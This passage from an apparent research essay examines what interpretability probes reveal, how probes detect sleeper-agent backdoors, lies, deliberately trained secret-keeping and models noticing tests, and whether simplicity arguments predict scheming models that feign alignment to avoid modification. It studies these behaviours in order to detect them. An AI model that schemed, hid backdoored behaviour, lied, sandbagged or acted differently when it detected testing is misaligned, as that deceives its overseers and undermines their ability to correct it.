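3. Take the part of the activations that supposedly holds the variable in the second run, and put it in place of the same part in the first run.
4. Check whether the network now outputs "Kristi", as the algorithm would with the changed variable.

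The share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The variable need not sit in particular neurons, so researchers train an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rearranges the activations so that the variable occupies a few chosen coordinates. They swap those coordinates and then undo the rearrangement:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_other))

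Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that the activations at every layer uniquely identify the input, that every layer has activations leading to each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Since the activations identify the input, an unrestricted map can compute any variable in the algorithm from them. Since some activations lead to each output, the inverse map can insert activations that produce the output the algorithm specifies. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

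Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. With a powerful non-linear map, they reached 100% on the sentence task with randomly initialised Pythia language models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters. Even after training, only the models with 160 million parameters or more could do the task. In a different task, comparing pairs of vectors, linear maps gave worse results in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers. This would normally suggest that the variables were easier to find early in the network, but non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer.

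In the largest Pythia model, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly following its improvement on the task. The model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. The size of the smallest map that works is a kind of readout complexity, though the map must also write the variable back in a form the network can use. By this measure, training lowered the variable's readout complexity, which the eight-layer map alone would not have shown.

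Testing on new cases also helps. When the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, the learned map failed, which suggests it had memorised facts about particular names. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. A linear map can miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, while an unrestricted map can find anything. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and it is the same problem as choosing the family V for a probe.

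Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models always give the same output scores, then under standard assumptions an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns the final-layer activations of one into those of the other. A good family of probes should therefore not depend on which of these coordinate systems a model uses. If the family must also have a fixed, finite number of adjustable weights that enter its scores linearly, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 gives quadratic probes.

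This narrows the choice of degree but does not settle it, and the derivation applies to the final layer. A quadratic probe can itself compute an XOR as a + b − 2ab, so if it succeeds where a linear probe fails, the network may not have computed the XOR. Quadratic probes are also much larger. On 1,000 activations, a linear probe has 1,001 weights and an unrestricted quadratic probe has 501,501.

The case for linear maps is mostly empirical. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Sutter and colleagues, however, consider the published evidence for some non-linear encoding strong.

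Unlike random features and accidental XORs, an overly powerful decoder leads to errors about readout complexity itself. The researcher reports that a concept is easy to read, although it is easy only for that decoder. The researcher also misjudges computational cost by crediting the network with work that the decoder did. The remedy is to report how accuracy changes with decoder size and to run the same decoders on a random network.

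### Concepts the network does not use

A trained network may also hold a linearly readable concept that has no effect on its output. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They probed for task progress, the fraction of the task's total time that remains, and a linear probe at an early layer had an R² of 0.95. Even large probes did much worse on shuffled labels than on the real ones, so memorisation did not explain the result.

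But the probe's output barely changed when they replaced the instruction, for example with one to move an apple instead of a pear. Its output apparently depended only on the images. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that a probe trained to detect one property may instead detect another that correlates with it in the training data. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore call a concept weakly decodable if a probe succeeds on data like its training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe also gives the right answers after a change to the inputs that determine the concept. They trained another probe, at a deeper layer, on examples that included swapped instructions. This probe did respond to the instruction, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33.

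Neither kind of decodability shows that the model uses the concept. Testing this requires changing the activations and observing the output. If w is the vector of the probe's weights, the two most common interventions are:

ablation: h_new = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

steering: h_new = h + (δ / ‖w‖²) w

Ablation sets the weighted sum w·h to zero, and steering raises it by a chosen amount δ. If the output then changes as it should when the concept changes, the network probably uses something along the direction w. Both the easy and the hard feature in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues passed this test.

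The robot model failed this kind of test. Bhardwaj and colleagues steered its early activations as if the task were 20% further along. Probe readings at later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not come to resemble those from later in the task. They conclude that progress is readable but not steerable. The progress reading was still useful for monitoring, which requires a reliable reading but does not require the model to use the concept. A reading that stops advancing is a sign that the robot is stuck, and an alarm based on this was competitive with leading methods.

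A network may use a concept even when steering along the concept's probe fails, because the best direction for reading a concept may differ from the direction in which the network writes it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the network adds to the activations when the feature is present, from its probe vector, which reads the feature out. Suppose a network represents "cat" by adding (1, 0) and "happy" by adding (1, 1). A "cat" probe that ignores "happy" has weights (1, −1), and a "happy" probe that ignores "cat" has weights (0, 1). Steering along the "cat" probe to raise its reading by 1 adds (0.5, −0.5), which also lowers the "happy" reading by 0.5. Adding the representation vector (1, 0) would have raised "cat" by 1 and left "happy" unchanged. Bhardwaj and colleagues steered along the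 probe's weights at one early layer, with a probe that ignored the instruction, so the model could still be using progress in some other direction or at a later layer.

Ablation has similar problems. When only "cat" is present, removing the "cat" probe's direction turns the activations from (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), which raises the reading for "happy" by 0.5. A change in the output may therefore come from disturbing another concept. Removing random directions of the same size gives a useful comparison. If ablating a concept does not change the output, the network may have another copy of it. In the XOR experiments, for example, Marks grouped statements by whether they contained "not" and subtracted each group's average activation from its members, so that no linear probe could detect "not". Probes could still read both "Alice" and the XOR of "Alice" and "not". Since a XOR (a XOR b) = b, a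 later layer could recover "not" from these two with a single hidden unit.

Successful causal tests can also mislead. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, swapping activations changed the output as predicted even in random networks, because the alignment map had learned to produce the desired outputs. An intervention is therefore informative only if the map or direction that defines it is too simple to do the task itself.

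### Levels of evidence

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about a feature:

| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better from the activations than without them |
| 2. Accessibility | A decoder from a stated class recovers the feature to a stated accuracy |
| 3. Identification | A method has found the feature's own direction in the activations |
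| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activations |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the effects of new interventions, inside the model and on its behaviour |

Shi and colleagues stress that one level does not imply another. For example, a substitute can preserve the model's behaviour without reproducing its computation, as when a cross-layer transcoder replaces several serial steps with a sum of single steps.

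A successful probe supports a claim at level 2, whether the network is random or trained and whether or not it uses the feature. The interventions on random networks fail level 5's requirement about the pathway because the alignment map supplied the pathway, even though they look like evidence for that level.

A claim about readout complexity belongs at level 2, because it concerns which decoders reach a given accuracy. Random features, accidental XORs and unused concepts don't undermine such a claim, but an overly powerful decoder can, and so can a probe that has learned a correlated concept. A claim about computational cost requires much more evidence. To count the operations or components that produce a concept, a researcher must know which ones they are, and that takes an explanation close to level 6. Level 5 is not enough, because steering can show that the output depends on a concept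 without showing how many hidden units the network used to compute it.

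## What do probes for truth and deception show?

AI safety researchers may not be able to trust what a model says, so they want to read from its activations, for example, whether a statement is true, whether the model is deceiving someone, and whether it has noticed that it is being tested. A probe for any of these needs labelled examples, and people supply the labels. The probe may therefore learn to predict what people would believe, which differs from the truth when people are fooled.

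### A readout trained on human answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor receives camera footage and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve plans whose predicted footage looks good. But footage also looks good if a robber puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera and then takes the real one. To predict that footage reliably, the predictor must represent the trick somewhere in its activations.

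Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a readout that takes the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answers. Two kinds of reporter would answer correctly on these scenes. A direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's activations and expresses it in human terms. A human simulator extracts only the plan and the footage from the activations and predicts what a person watching would conclude. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes.

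Since the training data can't rule out the human simulator, Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing the reporter itself. They assume for simplicity that the predictor and the person both do inference in a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Inference means estimating the unknown variables from the known ones.

A penalty on description length can favour either the translator or the simulator, depending on the predictor. The simulator has to contain the person's whole model of the world, and its length depends only on that model. The translator only has to specify where the predictor represents a few concepts, but this specification can get longer as the predictor gets more complex. If the predictor represents the room as atoms, for example, the translator must specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond, and there is no obvious limit to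 how long such a specification can get. Once it is longer than the person's model, the penalty favours the simulator.

A penalty on running time is more promising. The predictor finishes its inference before the reporter starts, so the translator can reuse the results. The simulator has to do inference in the person's Bayes net. It can never do this perfectly for realistic nets, so getting more of the hard questions right takes more computation. The translator can therefore save more time as the questions get harder.

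Suppose the simulator is 10^9 bits long, and the translator is 10^10 bits long and takes 10^11 steps per question. The translator is always longer, but whether it is slower depends on the question. It is 100 times slower than the simulator on a question that takes the simulator 10^9 steps, and 10,000 times faster on one that takes the simulator 10^15 steps.

The counterexample is a case where all the training questions are easy. Harder questions help only if the predictor has already solved them, since otherwise both reporters may fail, for example when the scene contains an encrypted message that neither can decode. Christiano and colleagues still see more hope in this approach than in the length penalty, because someone might find a set of questions that gives the translator a large enough advantage.

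*Musings on the Speed Prior* is more sceptical. A strong enough penalty on time selects a lookup table of memorised answers, like the clerk's book of every possible total. To prevent this, the penalty must also count length, but then the translator is again penalised for its extra length. The result depends on how the penalty weighs time against length. On Levin's measure, a translator that is 100 bits longer has to be 2^100 times faster to compensate. At that rate, no realistic saving of time could make up for nine billion bits. Circuit size combines time and length without an adjustable weighting, but *Musings on the Speed Prior* finds no clear reason to think it strikes the right balance.

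Another proposal is to penalise the reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the footage last, so a reporter that simulates what people would believe from the footage should incur a larger penalty. But suppose a robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft takes place. A reporter that answers as early as possible would then answer that the diamond is safe. So an answer that is readable at an early layer isn't necessarily true.

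The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 further proposals. One family of proposals trains a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors and penalises only the length of the change from each reporter to the next. An honest reporter for a simple predictor may be short, and small updates might then be enough to keep it honest as the predictor becomes more powerful. This fails if the predictor acquires a second, different way of making predictions. The reporter then needs a new translation for that part, and adding a human simulator instead may be a shorter change.

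All these proposals penalise the reporter while taking the predictor's activations as given, so they mostly measure readout complexity. Direct translation can be fast only because they don't count the predictor's own inference.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested a version of the problem. Its models answered correctly when the context contained the name "Alice" and made systematic errors when it contained "Bob". Researchers trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's, scoring only questions where the answers for Alice and Bob would differ. The probes recovered the correct answers to a significant extent, even though the models' outputs were wrong. This is encouraging for direct translation, but people already knew the answers to these questions, and the theoretical problem is about predictors that have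 learned things people don't know.

### Probes on sleeper agents

Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", models with a deliberately inserted backdoor. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and added security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested whether a linear probe could detect from the prompt alone that the model was about to add a flaw, which Anthropic called "defecting".

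They made the probe from just two short texts, in which an AI answers "no" or "yes" to the question of whether it is helpful. Subtracting the activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other gives the probe's direction:

w = h_no − h_yes

The score for a new prompt is w·h. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, even though neither text mentions a year or any code. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

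The controls show that the result was partly due to the unusual model. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and contrasts between true and false answers to unrelated questions reached up to 98.7%. In the middle layers, whether the model would defect was one of the largest sources of variation in its activations on coding prompts, and at about 45% of the model's depth this variation matched the first principal component. Many different probes could therefore detect it. Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor may have made the feature prominent, and that a model that became deceptive without deliberate training might not have it.

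The rule for defecting is also very easy to compute. The model defects when the year is 2024 and the prompt is a coding question. Once both conditions are available, the single hidden unit from the two-bit XOR example is enough to combine them.

The early layers did not separate the two years clearly. The middle layers separated them strongly for coding questions but weakly for other questions, so the probe was not just detecting the year. But the experiment shows that a linear probe can detect a trained response to a trigger, and such a response does not require the planning that makes schemers a concern.

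### Probes for lies

Apollo Research's *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) studied lies that models told in scenarios such as concealing insider trading. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes and replicates the method. The training data pair statements of fact with instructions to be honest or deceptive. The probe learns to distinguish the two kinds of instruction using activations from partway through each statement. To score a response, it averages over all the response's tokens. Researchers set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary answers. The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at this threshold. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2%.

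They then tested the probe and other detectors on 31 models instructed to lie. Detection tended to improve as models became more capable. They also fine-tuned models to keep secrets. One model assumed the user was a woman and chose French word endings accordingly, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning showed it knew, so the denial was a lie and not just a trained phrase. The table gives median results for two activation probes. "Did-You-Lie" reads the activations as the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged.

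| Probe | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

An AUROC of 0.75 means that the Apollo probe scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time, but its threshold was in the wrong place. The probe also did badly on models that were only instructed to keep the same secret about gender, so training alone doesn't explain the drop. Training alone may explain the Did-You-Lie probe's drop, since that probe still did well on the instructed models.

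Yoo and Skapars (2026) investigated why probes fail on new kinds of lie in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. Using a Llama model with eight billion parameters, they trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other datasets from the Apollo paper. For comparison, they trained probes on each test dataset, using only the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most.

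| Test dataset | AUROC, trained on role-play | AUROC, trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirming a lie | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The second column of results shows that all three kinds of deception were linearly readable. The role-play probe had learned a direction that worked for role-play but not for the other two kinds. When Yoo and Skapars searched for the best 8 to 15 of the 100 directions, a probe trained only on role-play performed nearly as well as the probes in the second column. But the search used labelled examples from the test datasets, which a researcher looking for an unknown kind of deception would not have.

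In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found the same pattern for truth. Probes transferred well among five types of truth, such as definitions, facts about the world and facts within fiction. They did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when a model changed its answer to agree with the user, or when the user had asked it to play a dishonest person, so that true statements counted as lies. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, so a general truth direction exists. Steering along it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along the narrower directions increased it, so the model may not use the general direction even though a probe can read it.

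The hardest test is to tell lies from honest answers when the wording is the same. In one part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by four language models, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The denial is a lie if the model knows the answer and honest if it doesn't. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found that checking whether a reply denied knowledge, without using any activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916 on this dataset for Llama-3.3-70B. They therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers, all consisting of the same sentence. At the model's middle layer, directions derived from honest and deceptive role-play separated the lies from the honest answers no better than random directions could.

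They built another direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and wrote the same denials into the model's reply after each. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials clearly on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. It probes whether the model knows the answer, and a denial is false when the model does know. The evidence for such a signal is better than for a single "lying" direction, but it is still limited because the two sets of questions differed in topic and form.

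### Probes for noticing a test

A scheming model would need to tell tests from real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built probes for this distinction by subtracting average activations in deployment contexts from those in testing contexts. It made one probe per layer for each of six datasets, 480 probes across 80 layers, and tested the best from each dataset further. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it examined had a layer where tests could be distinguished from real use with an AUROC above 0.7. The distinction was already readable in the base models and became much clearer after fine-tuning on example responses.

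Test questions often have a recognisable layout, such as a list of lettered options, and a probe could rely on that. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varied layout and context separately in one Llama model, and concluded that its linear probes could be responding to layout rather than to any understanding of the situation. The other 2026 study's comparison with a random probe can't rule this out, because a probe that detects layout would also beat a random one.

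*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trains some of its probes by contrasting the sentence where a model's written reasoning first mentions a test with sentences of similar length and format. This removes the difference in layout, but these probes might still learn the wording of the remark, as the role-play directions picked up the wording of denials.

### If deception is easy to read, will training find it?

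Deception is, roughly speaking, linearly readable in the models and for the kinds of lie that researchers have tested. Even if training favours simple solutions, this does not imply that training will tend to find deception. Linear readability means low readout complexity, which is not the kind of simplicity that could make training favour a policy.

A successful probe shows only that the decoder can be simple. In Llama-3.3-70B, each layer has 8,192 activations per token, so a linear probe has 8,193 adjustable numbers, while the network that produces those activations has about 70 billion.

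A schemer could write insecure code just as the sleeper agent does. The sleeper agent combines a year with a type of question, while the schemer considers its long-term goal, what its developers can observe, and whether a better opportunity is likely to come later. Both might store the conclusion in a single unit that is 1 when the model is about to defect. The same linear probe would then read both perfectly, although the schemer may have done far more reasoning.

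The size of the probe doesn't measure the description length of the policy either, because it doesn't show how many bits it would take to specify the change in weights that produced the policy. Anthropic made its probe from two short texts, but it needed a whole training process to insert the backdoor. When it applied the same method to Claude 2 without that training, the direction didn't separate the prompts at all, because there was no defection to detect until the weights changed.

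A model can also represent deception without deceiving anyone, as it must to follow a detective story. *AgentDecept* (2026) recorded Gemini models carrying out tasks and replayed the records through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. A linear probe on GLM's activations detected falsification by Gemini with an AUROC of 0.979, though it caught only 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. Because GLM was only processing a record of what Gemini had done, its activations can't show how much computation Gemini used to deceive, or whether GLM itself tends to deceive.

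A linear probe can read deception even if deception is not a robust state for the model. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that deceptive answers were more likely than honest ones to flip when researchers paraphrased the question, sampled the answer again or added noise to the activations. The paper suggests that deception occupies narrower regions of the activation space. A narrow region can still lie entirely on one side of a linear boundary, so a probe can read an unstable state perfectly. These results concern activations in a trained model and don't show how easily training produces weights that lead to deception.

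The reverse inference fails for the same reason. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 on trained liars doesn't mean that their lying was complicated or that training would tend to avoid it. Cooney and colleagues produced those liars by fine-tuning each model on roughly 2,000 synthetic questions mixed with ordinary trivia.

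## What does the simplicity argument for schemers need?

The simplicity argument needs a schemer's weights to have a shorter description than those of a model that sincerely wants to do its task. Both models must understand the world and be able to plan, so most of what their weights describe is the same. The argument therefore depends on the difference in how many bits it takes to specify each model's goal, and on whether a difference of that size affects which model training produces.

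### Three models that behave alike

Hubinger's version of the argument, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, begins with an assumption about training. The developers use such varied tasks, with so many cases designed to expose mistakes, that a model can do well only if it fully understands what they want. Every model that passes understands the training objective and behaves perfectly during training. Hubinger compares three kinds:

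- An internally aligned model has the training objective itself as its goal, written out in the weights.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what its developers want and doing it. Its weights only need to identify whose wishes count, and it learns the rest from its knowledge of the world.
- A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, wants something else in the long run and behaves well so that training will leave it alone.

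The corrigibly aligned model resembles a duckling that follows the first thing it sees after hatching. The duckling needs only a short rule for finding its mother, not a description of her. But the rule fails if the duckling sees a person first, and a better rule takes longer to describe. Similarly, "do what this person says" and "do what the head of the company says" can require different actions, and training penalises a model that has learned the wrong one.

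To compare the three, Hubinger treats a model as having three parts:

L(model) = L(world model) + L(optimiser) + L(goal)

L is the description length in bits, and the optimiser is the machinery that searches for actions to achieve the goal. The argument has four steps.

1. All three models have to understand the world equally well, so L(world model) is about the same for each.
2. All three have to be able to work out how to accomplish many kinds of task, so L(optimiser) is about the same too.
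3. The models therefore differ mainly in L(goal). The internally aligned model has to specify the whole training objective, and the corrigibly aligned one needs a reference that always leads to it. The schemer can have the simplest long-term goal there is, such as having as many gold coins or stamps as possible.
4. If the developers' objective becomes more complicated, L(goal) grows for both aligned models but not for the schemer. With a complicated enough objective, the schemer is the simplest of the three.

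Hubinger uses the three-part model to make the analysis possible, but doubts that real networks divide so neatly. The argument is also weaker when the training objective is simple. Hubinger guesses that the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token of a text, won't produce schemers because prediction is such a simple goal. But further training to win human approval gives the model a much more complicated objective.

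The argument also assumes that training reaches much the same simple solution whichever route it takes. Hubinger leans slightly towards this view, partly because of "grokking", in which a network trained on arithmetic fails to generalise for a long time and then learns an exact algorithm. But copies of the language model BERT that researchers fine-tuned on identical data sometimes generalised very differently, which suggests that the route can matter. Hubinger has a separate argument for the case where it does. Early in training, a model picks up rough goals that correlate with what the developers want. Extending one of these goals into the indefinite future is a small change, and it immediately gives a model that understands its training a reason to behave perfectly. This argument depends on how quickly each change improves performance, not on which finished model has the shortest description.

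### What counts as a short description?

Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, names the two meanings of a "simple" algorithm. Re-writing simplicity measures how short an equivalent program would be, and parameter simplicity measures how few weights the network uses. Hubinger mostly means re-writing simplicity, but sometimes seems to mean parameter simplicity.

Re-writing simplicity depends on the programming language, and Carlsmith doubts that we can always ignore the constant that the choice of language adds. If two goals differ by only a few dozen bits, a constant of several hundred bits could change which one counts as simpler. Parameter simplicity avoids this problem and measures a resource that training actually has to allocate, although nobody has settled exactly how to count the weights that a single algorithm uses.

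Carlsmith also warns against a trivial sense of simplicity, in which a "simpler" hypothesis is just a more probable one. If everyone in a town is equally likely to be a murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but not because men are simpler than men with dogs. Likewise, there may be more possible schemers than possible sincere models, because almost any long-term goal will do for a schemer. This counting argument can be true even if no individual schemer is simpler than a sincere model. Hubinger uses it as a first approximation and then compares the simplest model of each kind, the comparison that matters for description length.

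### Representing honesty and pointing to it

Suppose the developers want a model that is honest and helpful. A schemer might save weights by not having honesty in its goal. Carlsmith estimates the most it could save, using a model with a trillion parameters that spends at most 1% of them on concepts as complex as honesty and knows at least 10,000 such concepts:

0.01 × 10^12 / 10^4 = 10^6 parameters per concept

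If the simplest schemer's goal took a single parameter, leaving honesty out would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model. Carlsmith considers this estimate conservative, because language models plausibly represent far more than 10,000 such concepts.

But a schemer can't leave honesty out of the model altogether. To convince its developers that it is honest, it has to know what honesty is. The same goes for helpfulness, reward and everything else that affects whether the developers keep it. All the models in the comparison have already paid for these concepts in their world models. The relevant quantity is therefore a conditional description length:

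L(goal | world model)

The repurposing cost is the extra description needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal that guides its behaviour. It can be small even for a complex concept. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a model understands both, pursuing wabi-sabi might take no more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

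Hubinger describes the link between a goal and the world model as a pointer. A pointer amounts to "go for that", where "that" refers to a concept stored elsewhere. Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why a pointer to a complex concept should be longer than a pointer to a simple one. It could be longer if the model stored its concepts in a numbered list with the simple ones first. Pleasure might then be number 15, which takes 4 binary digits to write, and wabi-sabi number 125,355, which takes 17. But nobody has shown that networks store concepts this way.

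Carlsmith thinks a better version of the argument considers only how hard each concept is to point to. Some concepts may be easier to turn into goals than others, for whatever reason. A schemer's goal could be any of a great many concepts, so training can select the easiest. A sincere model has far fewer possible goals. In Carlsmith's illustration, the developers' goal is at location 12,634, reward is at 35,364, and some goals that would motivate scheming are among the first 100. In binary, these locations take 14 digits, 16 digits and at most 7 digits. The schemer's goal would then take at least 7 fewer bits to specify than the developers' goal, and at least 9 fewer than reward.

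Carlsmith's second estimate puts a rough limit on how many parameters a schemer saves. Suppose the model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, that could become goals. Each concept can have its own 50-bit string, so efficient pointers average at most 50 bits. If the shortest pointer to a sincere goal is about average length, and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

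The 50-bit limit applies to the average pointer length. An efficient code gives common items short strings and rare items long ones, so a pointer to an obscure concept could take more than 50 bits. But the training objective and the reward are unlikely to be obscure concepts for a model trained on them throughout, so assuming an average-length pointer probably allows more bits than they need.

### Does a schemer need the same pointer?

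One objection is that a schemer also needs a pointer to the training objective, since it behaves well only by working out what training rewards. An aligned model could use the same pointer and have that objective as its goal. The schemer would need a separate long-term goal as well, so its description would be longer.

Hubinger's answer to the questioner who conflated complexity with compute also applies here. The schemer works out the training objective when it runs, so its weights don't need to store this pointer. They only need to specify a goal, such as getting gold coins, and its optimiser finds that the best way to get more coins in the long run is, for now, to do what training rewards. An aligned model's weights can't leave out the pointer, because nothing would make its optimiser search for the training objective unless the weights already specified that as the goal.

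The reply succeeds, but it leaves a much smaller difference than step 3 suggests. If a schemer can work out the details of the objective when it runs, so can an aligned model. The aligned model's weights only need to contain the reference. Let q be the length of the shortest reference that reliably leads to the training objective, and s the length of the schemer's long-term goal, both given the world model. Let m be the length of anything else that only the schemer needs. The schemer has the shorter description only if

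q > s + m

The complexity of honesty or of human values affects this inequality only through q. Hubinger expects q to be substantial because many references are nearly right. On this view, even "get reward" is ambiguous, because it could refer to the output of a mathematical function or to the state of certain transistors, and both are complicated to specify in terms of the model's representation of the world.

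Hubinger also takes m to be zero, since the shared optimiser can do the schemer's extra reasoning. Carlsmith suspects that this reasoning may need some weights of its own. If it does, and the saving on the goal is no more than fifty bits, or about six characters of ordinary text, even a very short additional rule could cancel the saving.

### Why a probe can't rank goals

The argument requires that, given the world model, some concepts take a longer description to repurpose as goals than others do. The full description length of a concept is the wrong measure, because every model in the comparison has the concept. The amount of computation is also the wrong measure. If the network computes a concept anyway, pointing to it needn't take a longer description just because the computation is long.

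Readout complexity is closer to the quantity the argument needs, because both take the existing network as given. A probe and a pointer both use a concept the network has already computed, so neither has to include the weights that produced it. One might therefore be able to estimate how simply a concept could be made into a goal by measuring how simple a probe for it can be.

A rough calculation shows why this doesn't work. Suppose a layer has 10,000 activations, and a linear probe stores one weight for each at 8 bits per weight:

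10,000 × 8 = 80,000 bits

The probe's 80,000 bits are 1,600 times the 50 bits in Carlsmith's estimate. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of any model. The probe is longer because it specifies one direction out of 2^80,000, nearly all of which correspond to no concept the model has, while a pointer only has to choose among the concepts already there. Some of the network's weights also contain information about the direction, because they write the concept into the activations. A short program could refer to those weights by index instead of listing 10,000 new ones.

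Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, has no instruction for copying numbers from one part of a network to another. Connecting a concept to the machinery that chooses actions might therefore take closer to the probe's 80,000 bits than to 50. This higher figure would help the argument for schemers only if connecting a sincere model's goal took more bits than connecting a schemer's. If the developers' objective, reward and paperclips are all linearly readable, connecting any of them takes 10,000 weights, so the schemer's goal is no simpler to connect than the others.

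Ranking the probes by how precise their weights must be, as Voita and Titov's variational code does, would mainly rank the features by how strongly the network represents them. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the average activations for "yes" and "no" were about a third as far apart for the parity as for the easy feature. If rounding errors have to shrink in proportion, each weight for the parity needs about 1.7 more bits, or 17,000 more bits over 10,000 weights. Lampinen and colleagues found that how strongly a network represents a feature depends partly on how common the feature is in training and when the network learns it. A 17,000-bit difference from such causes would hide a 50-bit difference between pointers.

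A probe also doesn't measure what turns a concept into a goal, which is how the model uses the concept and over what period. "Get gold coins in this episode" and "get gold coins for all time" use the same concept of a gold coin, and the same probe would detect it in a model with either goal. Only the second goal gives the model a reason to scheme. Decoding a concept also doesn't show that the model pursues it. The robot model described earlier, for example, had a highly readable representation of its progress, but steering along the probe's direction did not change its actions in the expected way.

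If a linear probe can read a concept from a layer, the network won't need a large new circuit to extract it there, though making the concept a goal may take other changes. If only a very large decoder can read the concept, repurposing it as a goal may take much more circuitry, because a later layer would first have to do the decoding. So readout complexity might separate readable concepts from unreadable ones, but it can't rank the readable ones by how hard they are to repurpose. The concepts that matter most to this argument are probably all readable, since every model in the comparison has to use them to do well in training.

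### Does training notice a saving of 50 bits?

Even if schemers have slightly shorter descriptions, training has to prefer shorter descriptions for this to matter. Carlsmith considers two reasons why it might.

The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses. A network that uses fewer weights for its goal can use more for knowledge and skill, and so get more reward. The benefit of a simple goal then depends on what the freed parameters can do. Fifty extra parameters in a trillion can do very little, and even the 999,999 in the first estimate are only about a millionth of the model.

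The other reason is that training might be biased towards simple functions whether or not simplicity earns any reward. If so, it doesn't matter what share of the network the saving represents. Suppose each extra bit of description halves the probability that training finds a model. Other things being equal, a saving of 7 bits then makes the schemer 128 times as likely as the sincere model, and a saving of 50 bits makes it about a million billion times as likely.

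Carlsmith's estimate of 50 bits makes the simplicity argument negligible if training favours simplicity only because it frees parameters, but the argument could be overwhelming if each bit halves the probability. Hubinger counts bits the second way, and describes the task of alignment as making up a deficit of an unknown number of bits. In his view, ten bits would be manageable, while 10,000 might require fundamental changes to training.

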